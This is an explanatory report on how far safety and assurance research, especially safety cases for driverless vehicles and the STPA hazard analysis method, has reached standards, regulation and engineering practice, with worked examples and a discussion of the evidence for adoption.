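# Which Safety and Assurance Research Changes Engineering Practice

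## What it means for research to be adopted, and how it is traced

Safety research looks for ways to keep machines from causing harm, and assurance research looks for ways to justify confidence, before release, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The machines studied include autonomous systems, such as driverless cars, which choose their actions without continuous human direction, and frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Engineers rely on some published methods and have never used others, and the number of papers on a subject can be a poor guide to which methods they use.

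An adversarial example is an input, often an image, that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini kept a list of papers about adversarial examples, which had 13,697 entries when it stopped updating in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. Waseda's automatic continuation of the list had added 2,806 more by 1 September 2026. Working engineers paid the subject little attention, at least a few years ago. In *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 data scientists and data engineers about this and related attacks. Almost none had tested a model against these attacks before release or considered doing so, and none reported monitoring for them afterwards.

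A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The literature on safety cases is almost certainly much smaller, though no comparable list of papers seems to exist. Yet California now requires a safety case from companies that want to run driverless vehicles commercially, under rules that its Department of Motor Vehicles announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The case must cover hardware, software and operations. Companies must also complete 50,000 miles of testing at each phase for light vehicles, or 500,000 for heavy ones. The department adopted the rules on 28 April 2026, and some provisions take effect later than others.

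### Standards, guidance, regulation and company practice

A standard is a document, agreed by a recognised body, that sets out how something should be done. Following it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Guidance explains how to meet a rule or standard and adds no duties of its own. For instance, GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, summarises the UN's draft guidance on automated driving as offering explanations and examples "without introducing new obligations". A regulation is binding, and an agency can enforce it, for example by refusing a permit. AI laboratory practice is what the companies that train frontier models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, do when they build and release them, and it may not be based on any outside document.

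Many of the standards for vehicles and AI come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies. Once the members approve a proposed topic as a work item, a committee of experts writes a draft. The committee circulates the draft for comment, revises it, and sends it to the national bodies for a vote as a draft international standard. To pass, it needs two-thirds of the votes from the members taking part in the work. Comments submitted with the votes can lead to a final draft and another vote. Members normally review a published standard every five years and keep, revise or withdraw it.

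Standards take time to develop. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, counted 102 standards in progress that bear on AI safety in automated driving. Their tables show documents at every stage, which ISO marks with a code in the title: AWI for an approved work item, CD for a committee draft, DIS for a draft international standard and FDIS for a final draft. One of these documents, ISO/PAS 8800 on AI in road vehicles, was a new proposal when Adler and Klaes (2022) described it in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*. It was still a draft when Ullrich and colleagues published in November 2024, even though it is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can approve by a shorter route.

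Research can get into a standard through a single person. Tim Kelly of the University of York joined the British committee on ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics, by invitation, specifically to draft the standard's material on safety cases, according to the university's *Standardisation and Practice in Safety Critical Systems Engineering*.

Agencies also consult on regulations, but the agency makes the final decision, without a committee vote. California's DMV took three rounds of public comment on its driverless rules between April 2025 and February 2026, and explains the resulting changes in its *Final Statement of Reasons*. It dropped the word "completed" from its definition of a safety case because manufacturers have to keep refining the document throughout the life of the system. It declined to prescribe a standard because, in its view, no single overarching standard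 exists for automated driving, so each company must state which standards and methods it applied. But it drew on SAE J3016, the car industry's vocabulary of driving automation, to define remote drivers and remote assistants, as companies had asked.

### Five levels of uptake

Uptake means the use of a research result outside research. It has five levels, starting with citation, although citation is strictly still use inside research.

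1. Cited. Ullrich and colleagues discuss a proposed safety rating for AI components, AI-SIL, which they describe as still conceptual.
2. Named in guidance or a standard. ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, sets out how to use formal methods, meaning mathematical proof, to assess the robustness of neural networks.
3. Required by a regulator or contract. California requires a safety case for driverless vehicles.
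4. Used routinely by developers. AI laboratories train their chatbots on human ratings of the answers.
5. Shown to have changed a design or release decision. A carmaker postpones a launch because of what a hazard analysis (a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm) turned up, and there is a record of it.

Evidence for level 5 is scarce. The University of York quotes a letter from Bosch, the car-parts supplier, that credits safety case work with having "established release conditions" for its systems. This is close to level 5 evidence, but it doesn't identify any product that Bosch changed or held back.

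Methods do not reach these levels in order. Adler and Klaes reported in 2022 that the car industry already used assurance cases heavily. (A safety case is an assurance case whose main claim concerns safety.) The standards built around assurance cases were still new or unfinished, their acceptance by industry was "currently unclear", and Adler and Klaes knew of no AI regulation that considered them. The method had therefore reached level 4 among carmakers while level 2 was incomplete and, as far as they knew, level 3 was empty. "Heavily" deserves some caution, because they were drawing on their own projects with the industry and arguing for wider use of the method. However, they did not report heavy use everywhere. They found that practitioners and standards committees in mining, agriculture and manufacturing almost completely ignored assurance cases. A method's level therefore applies only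 to a particular industry at a particular date.

A method can also enter production, the version of a system that real users or customers depend on, without any standard, as training on human ratings did. Conversely, a company could meet a level 3 requirement on paper and build the same vehicle it would have built anyway.

### Three kinds of evidence and how each misleads

Citations and paper counts measure researchers' interest in each other's work, and some citations are critical. Mink and colleagues recount how researchers proposed a series of defences against adversarial examples that failed once attackers took the defence into account. Such a defence can keep collecting citations from the papers that broke it. Paper counts are also imprecise because a field's boundaries are hard to define. Waseda's continuation of the Carlini list uses a classifier, a program trained on the original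 entries, and shows every paper that scores 40% or more. Its August 2026 batch includes work on jailbreaks (prompts that get around a chatbot's safeguards), poisoned training data, and even the detection of SQL injection, an ordinary attack on website databases. The list's total is a reasonable sign of scale but shouldn't be used for more than that.

For standards and laws, the evidence of adoption is the text itself, which anyone can check. It shows only that a committee or agency wanted engineers to do something. A committee can include a method that no company uses, and the text of ISO/IEC 24029-2 doesn't show whether any developer has proved anything about a neural network because of it.

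Summaries of legal texts need particular care because they can be imprecise about requirements or get dates wrong. The DMV's press release describes companies preparing a safety case. The *Final Statement of Reasons* specifies that they must give the department a comprehensive description of the case, with an account of how the evidence supports it, but not all of the evidence. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the UN's new driving regulation would enter into force in roughly one month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives governments six months to object first.

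Companies and practitioners provide the most direct evidence of what engineers do, but outsiders can rarely check it, and companies choose what to publish. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) argues that in machine-learning security, firms have strong reasons to protect their models but little reason to describe the protections, while academics can readily publish attacks, so the literature may underrepresent defences that companies use. If that is right, engineers defend against adversarial examples more often than the public record suggests. Firms also have a motive to publicise safety work that makes them look careful, which tends to make the record overstate such work.

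Interviews and surveys don't rely on companies' public statements, but their results depend on who answers. Mink and colleagues recruited through Upwork, a freelancing platform, and many of their interviewees built models for tasks such as estimating property values and forecasting sales. Their habits are weak evidence of how engineers work at a driverless-car company, and even weaker evidence of how they work at an AI laboratory in 2026.

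Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed a larger sample of 139 practitioners. They recruited partly through online communities, including one for a toolkit on adversarial robustness, which probably tilted the sample towards people who already cared about the subject. Even so, only 17.3% said that anyone had ever got around one of their AI systems, and when asked for details, only five people (3.6%) described what the researchers counted as an attack on machine learning. Two of those five described autonomous vehicles misreading images and doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose.

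As a check on the respondents, the questionnaire also included a made-up attack, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the finished model, and they were asked how relevant it was. As a group they rated it well below the real attacks, but some still reported high concern. Answers about defences are also ambiguous, because Grosse and colleagues counted measures such as documentation, fail-safe plans and incident response, any of which a company might have without having read a paper on adversarial machine learning.

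Universities also have a stake in showing that their research is used. In Britain they write impact statements for the Research Excellence Framework, a national assessment that helps decide how much public research funding each receives. York claims in its statement to have influenced projects and products worth more than £100 billion in total, but that figure doesn't measure how much its research added to them. York supports the claim with letters from companies and public bodies, many of which had worked with its researchers. The letters are evidence from people in a position to know, but York selected them to support its case.

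A claim of adoption is much more convincing when people with different motives support it. For example, a regulation that requires a method and reports of its use from engineers with no stake in it are far stronger evidence together than either is alone.

### The choice of cases

Nine bodies of research serve as the cases, and each has left enough of a public record to follow from first publication to present use or neglect. Five concern vehicles, aircraft and machine-learning security:

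- safety cases
- STPA, a hazard analysis method from MIT
- Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a formula for safe driving distance
- the mathematical verification of neural networks for aircraft
- defences against adversarial examples

Four come from AI laboratories:

- training models on human preferences
- interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model
- removing dangerous material from training data
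- capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a laboratory commits to stronger safeguards, along with safety cases for frontier models

The set deliberately includes both methods that engineers adopted and methods they mostly did not, to allow comparison between them. It cannot give a rate of adoption, because all nine are well known, whereas most research papers may never become known outside their field. Even if six of the nine were in routine use, it would not follow that developers use anywhere near two-thirds of safety research. Estimating that share would require taking a random sample of everything published and following each paper forward, including those that left no trace.

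## Safety cases: from York to a UN vehicle regulation

Engineers write safety cases because testing alone can rarely show that a system is safe enough. Suppose a driverless truck has no fatal crashes in the 500,000 test miles that California requires at each phase. If crashes happen independently and at a constant rate, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below three divided by the miles driven, or 600 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. The rate for all American traffic is a little over one. The test miles alone therefore can't rule out that the truck is several hundred times as dangerous as ordinary traffic. A company that wants to claim more has to add simulations, brake tests and analysis of what could go wrong, and write a safety case explaining how all this evidence together supports its claim.

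### Goal Structuring Notation

Early safety cases were mostly long prose documents, and readers could struggle to tell which evidence supported which claim. Researchers at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the 1990s to make the argument visible, and Tim Kelly's doctoral thesis, *Arguing Safety* (1998), set out a method for using it.

A GSN diagram is a tree. Rectangles hold goals, which are claims that can be true or false. Parallelograms hold strategies, which explain how a claim breaks down into smaller ones. Circles hold solutions, which are references to evidence. Rounded boxes give context, such as the conditions of use or the meaning of a term. Solid-headed arrows lead from a claim to whatever supports it, and hollow-headed arrows lead to its context. A small diamond under a goal marks it as unfinished.

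Kelly's method works from the top down. The engineer states the top claim, defines its terms, chooses a strategy for supporting it, records what the strategy depends on, and writes the sub-claims that the strategy calls for. Each sub-claim then goes through the same steps until it is narrow enough for a piece of evidence to support it directly. A much simplified case for an imaginary driverless truck might look like this:

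| Label | Element | Content |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | Top claim | The truck is acceptably safe to carry freight between depots A and B with nobody on board |
| C1 | Context for G1 | One motorway route, day or night, dry or raining, no snow or ice, at most 65 mph |
| C2 | Context for G1 | "Acceptably safe" means a lower rate of serious crashes than careful professional drivers have on that route |
| S1 | Strategy for G1 | Argue that the company has dealt with each hazard in its hazard log |
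| C3 | Context for S1 | The hazard log, which came from a hazard analysis such as STPA |
| G2 | Sub-claim | The truck stops before it hits a stationary vehicle in its lane |
| G3 | Sub-claim | The truck comes to a safe stop if a main sensor fails |
| G4 | Sub-claim | The hazard log leaves out no serious hazard |
| Sn1, Sn2 | Evidence for G2 | Braking tests with a full load on wet asphalt; detection results from recordings made in rain |
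| Sn3 | Evidence for G3 | Track tests in which engineers switch sensors off |
| Sn4 | Evidence for G4 | An outside team's review of the log against records of real truck crashes |

G2 can be checked with arithmetic. At 65 mph the truck covers about 29 metres per second. If Sn1 shows that it slows by 3 metres per second every second on a wet road, it needs 29² ÷ (2 × 3), or about 140 metres, to stop. A half-second delay before the brakes act adds about 15 metres. If Sn2 shows that the truck reliably detects stopped vehicles 200 metres away, G2 holds with around 45 metres to spare. At 75 mph, however, the truck would need about 204 metres, including the delay, so the same evidence would no longer support G2. Anyone who wanted to raise the speed limit in C1 could use the diagram to find which claims to recheck.

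G4 is much harder to support, because no test can show that a list of hazards is complete. The whole argument also falls short of proof. The University of York describes safety cases as "essentially abductive", meaning that they draw the best conclusion from the available evidence and are always open to challenge. GSN helps readers see which parts of the argument to challenge, but it does not check the quality of the evidence, so a tidy diagram can rest on weak tests.

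### From nuclear licences to car standards

Safety cases predate York's work on them and grew out of British nuclear licensing, which Parliament consolidated in the Nuclear Installations Act 1965. To keep a licence, an operator had to argue in writing that its plant was safe. Other industries took up the practice, often after a disaster. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended safety cases for offshore installations, and the government made them compulsory in regulations of 1992. AI laboratories have since borrowed the idea for frontier models.

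The Ministry of Defence also required safety cases in the 1990s, through Defence Standard 00-56, which covers the safety of military systems. York claims credit in its impact statement for the standard's 2017 revision, whose lead author was John McDermid of York. The revision builds on York's "4+1 principles" for software. The first four require engineers to identify what the software must do to keep the system safe, preserve the intent of these requirements when breaking them down, show that the software meets them, and deal with any new dangers the software introduces. The extra principle is that engineers' confidence in meeting the first four should match the risk. York can therefore claim to have shaped what the Ministry expects of a safety case, but the Ministry required safety cases long before the revision.

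York contributed to the car industry's guidance on safety cases from the start. ISO 26262 requires a safety case for a car's safety-related electronics. Its Part 10, a guideline that adds no requirements, explains how to build one, and Kelly joined the British committee for that part. York and Jaguar Land Rover were also the founding members of the safety case working group at MISRA, a British body best known for its rules on writing software for cars. According to MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024), the group's 2019 guidelines covered only the argument that ISO 26262 requires, so driverless operation needed further work.

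York also worked with engineers directly. Its statement lists 11 major projects with 27 industrial partners, worth about £24.2 million. Over the assessment period, it taught 666 people from 111 organisations in 12 countries on short courses and trained another 100 in-house at Jaguar Land Rover. It has also run a master's degree in the subject since 1995. A standard can require a company to produce a safety case, but someone there has to know how, so the courses may have mattered as much as the committee seats. However, attendance figures don't show what the engineers did back at work.

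In one of York's letters, a senior fellow at Britain's defence research laboratory doubted that there was any safety case in the world this work had not influenced. Taken literally, that claim covers bad safety cases as well as good ones.

### Nimrod and "paper safety"

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and exploded. All 14 people on board died. In the few years before the accident, BAE Systems had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod for the Ministry of Defence, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

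Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He concluded that fuel had most probably escaped and reached a very hot air duct. The design had put fuel and the duct close together for decades, the kind of danger the safety case was meant to find. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified" when it handed the work over. Many of those involved assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, and QinetiQ failed to challenge them. Haddon-Cave judged that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss, but that the safety case regime had produced "a culture of 'paper safety' at the expense of real safety".

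In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed STPA, argued that asking engineers to show that a system is safe invites confirmation bias, because they look for evidence that supports the conclusion and pay less attention to evidence against it. Hazard analysis instead starts with possible harms. She also objected that companies often write the safety case when the design is nearly finished and changes are expensive, and she found little evidence beyond anecdote that safety cases work. Leveson has her own method to promote, but Nimrod fits her account closely, since the people involved began with the conclusion that the aircraft was safe.

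Defenders of safety cases had seen some of these problems themselves. In *Are Safety Cases Working?* (2008), Kelly complained of cases that companies wrote to excuse a finished design, or filed and forgot. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep the method but reform it. He proposed calling the documents "risk cases", so that authors would start by thinking about risk. He also wanted them to be short, easy to understand and written mostly by the organisation that runs the system.

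York's researchers proposed pairing the safety argument with a confidence argument about how far to trust the evidence. For the truck, the safety argument is that the detector works at 200 metres in rain. The confidence argument would address whether the recordings include enough heavy rain, and whether engineers had tuned the detector on the same recordings they used to test it. York's statement presents this as a remedy for the weaknesses of safety cases like Nimrod's. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) goes further by having safety-case writers record and answer each "defeater", a specific reason why a claim might be false.

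These changes usefully give doubts a place in the document, but they don't change the incentives. The company that wants to release the product still writes the safety case, including the part about how much confidence the case deserves. Nimrod even had an independent adviser. Leveson's objection therefore seems right about safety cases that nobody examines critically, but much weaker where a capable reviewer can delay a release.

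### UL 4600 and the driverless-vehicle companies

ISO 26262 deals mainly with faults, such as a broken sensor or a software bug. A driverless car can also kill someone with every component working as designed, because its software misinterprets the sensor data. In March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (Uber ATG) hit and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. American crash investigators named the company's inadequate safety risk assessment as a contributing factor. Uber ATG later published the structure of its safety case in GSN, and York's statement cites it as an example of use beyond the university's partners.

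UL, an American standards organisation, published UL 4600 in April 2020, with the engineer Philip Koopman as its main author. It was the first standard to base the evaluation of a fully autonomous vehicle on a safety case. It specifies what the case has to address, including machine learning, maintenance, and the behaviour of people around the vehicle, but it lets the company choose the technology and tests and sets no pass mark for safety. It also lists known pitfalls that the company has to consider and requires independent assessment, both of which partly answer Leveson's criticism.

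Aurora, a driverless-truck company, bought Uber ATG and published its own safety case framework in 2021. The framework's top claim is that Aurora's vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, described its approach in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023), where the top claim is the absence of unreasonable risk. Neither company has released all of its evidence, so outsiders can see how the arguments are organised but mostly can't judge whether they hold.

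Aurora also made the safety case a condition of release. It had planned to begin driverless deliveries in Texas by the end of 2024, but moved the launch to April 2025 to finish validation. It announced that it had completed the safety case before the first commercial trips. The case probably contributed to the delay, although ordinary testing might have revealed the same gaps.

### AMLAS: machine learning inside a safety case

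In the truck example, G2 depends on a detector that learned from examples. Nobody wrote its rules, so engineers can't check them line by line. York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme worked on this problem. It began in 2018 with funding from the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British charity, and in 2021 published guidance called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems).

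AMLAS has six stages, each with its own argument pattern in GSN for engineers to fill in:

1. Define what the system needs from the machine-learning component. For the truck, this is detecting stopped vehicles early enough.
2. Turn that need into measurable requirements, such as a detection rate at 200 metres and a limit on how much it may fall in rain.
3. Justify the data, including whether they cover the conditions of use and whether the labels are accurate.
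4. Train the model, and record the choices made and the reasons for them.
5. Verify the model on data that the developers did not use in training.
6. Put the model into the vehicle, and check that the whole system copes with its remaining errors.

There is little evidence of AMLAS being used compared with safety cases in general. In *Ergo, SMIRK is safe* (2022), Markus Borg and colleagues followed every stage of AMLAS and published a complete safety case for the pedestrian detector in SMIRK, an emergency braking system. This is good evidence that people outside York can apply the guidance, but SMIRK is a demonstration that runs in a simulator, and no carmaker sells it.

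Hawkins, in *From research to practice*, describes the programme as working very closely with industry and regulators, but names no product that changed as a result. York's impact statement covers the period up to December 2020, just before AMLAS came out. According to the statement, early teaching on autonomy reached more than 70 engineers from 45 organisations and 80 people in the National Health Service.

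The statement also credits the programme with contributing to guidelines on autonomous mining machines, which an applicant had used in seeking regulatory approval. Two years later, Adler and Klaes reported that assurance cases were neglected in mining. The two accounts needn't conflict, since publishing a guideline is much easier than changing an industry's practice.

### What the UN regulations require

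On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two texts on automated driving that closely match in technical content but differ in legal force.

UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use type approval, where an authority must approve a vehicle type before anyone can sell it. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) gives the European Union, Japan and South Korea as examples. These countries recognise each other's approvals. The regulation is not yet in force. It fails if more than one-fifth of the parties object within the six months the UN notice allows. Otherwise it takes effect when that period ends, except in countries that have objected or chosen to delay.

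Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for a different group of countries, including the United States, China and Canada, and is not binding by itself. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the American vehicle safety regulator, each country is expected to start bringing some or all of the text into its own law, and to notify the UN in writing if it decides that it can't.

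The texts apply to systems that do all of the driving under defined conditions, including those that need a person ready to take over. Regulation 185 covers goods vehicles as well as cars and buses, as GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists them, so the imaginary truck would fall under it. A manufacturer has to do the following:

- **Driving.** Show that the system is at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver" and free of unreasonable risk. It must obey traffic law and must not cause collisions.
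- **Management.** Run a safety management system, with audits, from development until after release.
- **Testing.** Combine simulation, track tests and driving on real roads, and show that the simulations are credible.
- **Safety case.** Describe the system and the conditions it is for, explain the safety concept, and set out claims, arguments and evidence that it is safe enough.
- **Review.** Obtain an independent review of the case and submit it for official assessment. The assessor may run tests of its own.
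- **Monitoring.** Fit a data recorder, report critical events promptly, and send in safety data every year.

*First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) adds that the framework assumes the software won't learn on the road in ways that change how the vehicle drives.

The safety case is in paragraph 7.3 of Regulation 185 and paragraph 5.3 of the global text. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) calls it the draft global text's "center of gravity" and notes that the draft set no quantitative performance requirements. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026), Japan's representative similarly said that both drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests.

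This depends heavily on terms that the texts leave open. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, reviewed the January draft paragraph by paragraph and pointed out that it gives no way to measure a competent and careful driver. In the truck example, C2 would therefore have no number. The draft also requires manufacturers to cover "reasonably foreseeable" situations without indicating how many are enough, and doesn't specify whether the independent reviewer can be an employee of the company. Some gaps remained after adoption. A British paper from September 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, identified requirements in Regulation 185 that no assessment provision covers, and assessment provisions that match no requirement. Official guidance may settle some of this. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document*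 (2026), it could come up for adoption in March 2027.

The Alliance supported the global text and safety cases in principle, but opposed official review before release in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. It proposed that the regulator audit the documents instead, and argued that no jurisdiction yet has the technical capacity for assessments as deep as the draft describes. It also worried that plaintiffs could use a safety case in court against the company that wrote it. That could give a company a reason to leave its doubts out of the document, which the reforms after Nimrod were meant to prevent. The consumer group Consumer Reports (2026) disagreed about review, warning that without meaningful independent evaluation, a safety case risks "becoming a documentation exercise" in which the manufacturer alone decides whether the vehicle is safe enough.

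Nimrod suggests that both have a point. A safety case is easy to get wrong when only its author judges it, and a reviewer who lacks the skill or will to object adds little. The UN rules require review, but how much the review helps will depend on whom the authorities can hire.

National rules differ in how much they require. A 2022 European Union rule already required manufacturers to document that a fully automated system was free of unreasonable safety risks. China published a mandatory standard on 30 July 2026 that takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* (2026). IGARR's *China* (2026), a summary written in March, before the standard was published, lists safety case assessment among the standard's methods.

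The United States has no federal requirement for a safety case, and Sidley thinks it "almost certainly" won't write the UN text into its regulations. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and has proposed a chapter on safety cases, with comments open until July 2027. State rules vary widely. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (Ahsan, Al Hasan and colleagues, 2026) sorted the states by seven kinds of requirement as of January 2026, and a safety case was not one of the seven. California added a safety case requirement three months later. Texas, where Aurora began its driverless service, requires authorisation but sets comparatively brief conditions, such as having a recording device.

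### Whether safety cases reduce harm

No study seems to have compared accident rates between similar products developed with and without safety cases. Such a study would be hard to run because regulators usually impose the requirement on a whole industry at once, along with other changes. British offshore installations have had no disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since the 1992 regulations, but the government also moved offshore safety to a new regulator, and operators redesigned equipment and procedures. Waymo has published crash rates well below those of human drivers. Its safety case may have contributed, but its sensors, software, choice of cities and years of testing did too.

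In *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (2017), a report for NASA, David Rinehart, John Knight and Jonathan Rowanhill identified seven benefits that people claim for assurance cases and collected evidence for and against each. They reviewed more than 50 sources and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners. Much of the evidence was experience and opinion. It makes some of the benefits plausible, such as finding gaps in an argument by writing it out, but it can't show how many accidents assurance cases prevent.

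The Nimrod accident is evidence only about bad safety cases. Haddon-Cave's conclusion that a good one would have saved the aircraft is a judgement about something that didn't happen, but it is reasonable because the danger was a physical arrangement of pipes that a careful inspection could have found. A driverless vehicle's mistakes may be harder to find in advance.

The monitoring duties in the UN rules could eventually provide better evidence by letting regulators compare the claims in a safety case with what happens on the road. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission has tested indicators for this on a research dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. A measure based on the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If vehicles with well-reviewed cases had fewer dangerous moments than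 vehicles with weak ones, that would be the first direct sign that the quality of the argument matters. It would not be proof, because careful companies might both write better safety cases and build safer vehicles.

As of December 2026, safety cases have reached level 4 among makers of car electronics and at leading driverless-vehicle companies. They are at level 3 in California and in several older British industries, and Regulation 185 could bring type-approval countries to level 3 from early 2027. Aurora's delayed launch, like Bosch's letter, comes close to level 5, but the public record doesn't show that the safety case caused the delay. AMLAS is much further behind. Researchers have cited it and tried it out, but there is little public evidence that vehicle makers use it routinely.

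## STPA: a hazard analysis method from MIT

The hardest claim to support in the imaginary truck's safety case was that its hazard log leaves out no serious hazard. Engineers produce that log through hazard analysis, for which they have long relied on two methods. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), they list a system's components, ask how each could fail, and trace the effects up to the whole system. In fault tree analysis, which Bell Laboratories developed for the Minuteman missile in the early 1960s, they start from an accident and work down to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Engineers use both mainly to look for things that break. Nancy Leveson, the critic of safety cases, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) because accidents also happen when nothing breaks.

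### Accidents in which nothing fails

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes how NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999 even though its legs, sensors and software all worked as designed. Sensors in the legs were meant to detect touchdown so that the software could switch off the engines. Unfolding the legs also set off the sensors. Engineers expected this, but the software's requirements did not mention it, so the software switched off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

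Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which can be a person, a program or an organisation, sends control actions to a process and receives feedback about it. The controller uses this feedback to maintain a process model, which is its picture of the process's current state. Accidents happen when control fails to keep the system within safe limits. On Mars, the feedback was misleading, so the process model showed that the lander was already on the ground. STAMP counts broken parts as causes of accidents, along with missing requirements, confused operators and poor management.

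Leveson and Thomas write that STAMP omits no causes. A model that broad can fit any accident after it happens, so the useful test is whether engineers who use it find more problems beforehand.

### The four steps, applied to automatic emergency braking

An automatic emergency braking system monitors the road, warns the driver of a likely collision, and brakes if the driver does not react. An STPA of this system would go as follows.

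**Step 1: define the losses and hazards.** A loss is anything stakeholders find unacceptable, here death, injury or damage to vehicles. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions. One hazard is that the car gets too close to something ahead, and another is that it slows so abruptly that traffic behind cannot avoid it. Brake failure does not belong on the list of hazards because it is a possible cause of one. Inverting each hazard gives a safety constraint, such as that the car must keep a safe distance from objects ahead.

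**The second step is to draw the control structure**, a diagram of who or what controls what, and with which feedback. In *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection* (2022), the braking controller has three outputs: a braking signal with three strengths, a collision warning, and a status signal that carries the current braking strength to the car's speed controller. Feedback comes from sensors such as radar, cameras and wheel-speed sensors. The diagram also includes the driver as another controller of the same brakes.

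**Step 3: find the unsafe control actions.** A command is safe or unsafe only in a context. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph) and full braking slows it by 8 metres per second every second. It needs 20² ÷ (2 × 8), or 25 metres, to stop. If the sensors pick up a stationary car 40 metres ahead, the controller has 15 metres to spare, which the car covers in 0.75 seconds. The command to brake can then be unsafe in four ways:

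| How the command is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | No braking, although the stationary car is 40 metres ahead and the driver is not reacting |
| The controller gives it in the wrong situation | Full braking on a clear road with a lorry close behind |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | Full braking that starts more than 0.75 seconds after the stationary car is 40 metres away |
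| It stops too soon or lasts too long | Release of the brakes after 1.5 seconds, with the car still moving at 8 metres per second (18 mph) |

Each entry becomes a requirement, so its wording matters. The 2022 paper requires braking when an object is approaching and the system detects an imminent collision. A system that never detected anything would meet that requirement, so the paper has to treat detection separately. It is safer to word the requirement in terms of the real situation on the road than in terms of what the system detects.

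**Step 4: write loss scenarios.** These explain how an unsafe control action could come about, or how a correct one could fail to have its effect. Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024), in *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, look in four places, which for the braking system might give:

- The controller: its software ignores radar reflections from stationary objects, to avoid braking for road signs.
- The feedback: low sun blinds the camera.
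- The path of the command: the speed controller never receives the status signal and keeps calling for engine power.
- The process: the tyres are worn and the road is wet, so full braking is weaker than the designers assumed.

Engineers then change the design or add requirements to rule the scenarios out. American investigators of the 2018 Uber crash found that the company had programmed its test car to wait one second before emergency braking, to limit false alarms. A one-second delay is enough to cause a collision in the example above.

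### From recommended practice to standard

Carmakers could use STPA to analyse dangers that ISO 26262 mostly leaves out, those from functions that work as designed but aren't good enough. ISO 21448, the standard on "safety of the intended functionality", covers these dangers and includes guidance on STPA.

SAE International, which writes standards for the car and aerospace industries, set up a task force on STPA. Its chair, Mark Vernacchia, writes in *Learnings from Creation of SAE J3307* (2025) that the members set out in 2018 to write a standard, then learned that SAE would class their text as a "recommended practice". They published it for the car industry as J3187 in February 2022. SAE then published *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Recommended Practices for Evaluations of Safety-Critical Systems* (May 2023), which extended it to every industry.

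The standard itself, J3307, followed on 25 March 2025. J3187 explains how to carry out an STPA, while J3307 specifies what an analysis must include and which results engineers must document at each step. Vernacchia's launch talk, *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard* (2025), credits the work of practitioners from more than 47 companies over five years. General Motors, Ford, Volkswagen, Waymo, Google, Boeing and the American aviation regulator, the FAA, all had people on the task force. When one voter objected that the text should remain a recommended practice, the task force pointed out that it had used SAE's existing FMEA standard as its template.

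About 95% of the members already used STPA, so the standard is good evidence that experienced users could agree on the method, but weaker evidence that anyone else wanted it.

MIT keeps a list, *STPA in Industry Standards and Processes*, of documents that refer to the method in these and other industries. They differ a good deal in what they do with it:

| Treatment of STPA | Documents |
|---|---|
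| Mention it as one possible method | UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping; UL 2800-1 on connected medical devices; NIST SP 800-160 Volume 2 on cyber resilience |
| Recommend it or explain how to apply it | ISO 21448; SAE J3187; SAE AIR6913 on civil aircraft; the ICAO guidance on aviation safety; a draft of NEI 20-07 on digital controls in nuclear plants; an IET code of practice on security and safety |
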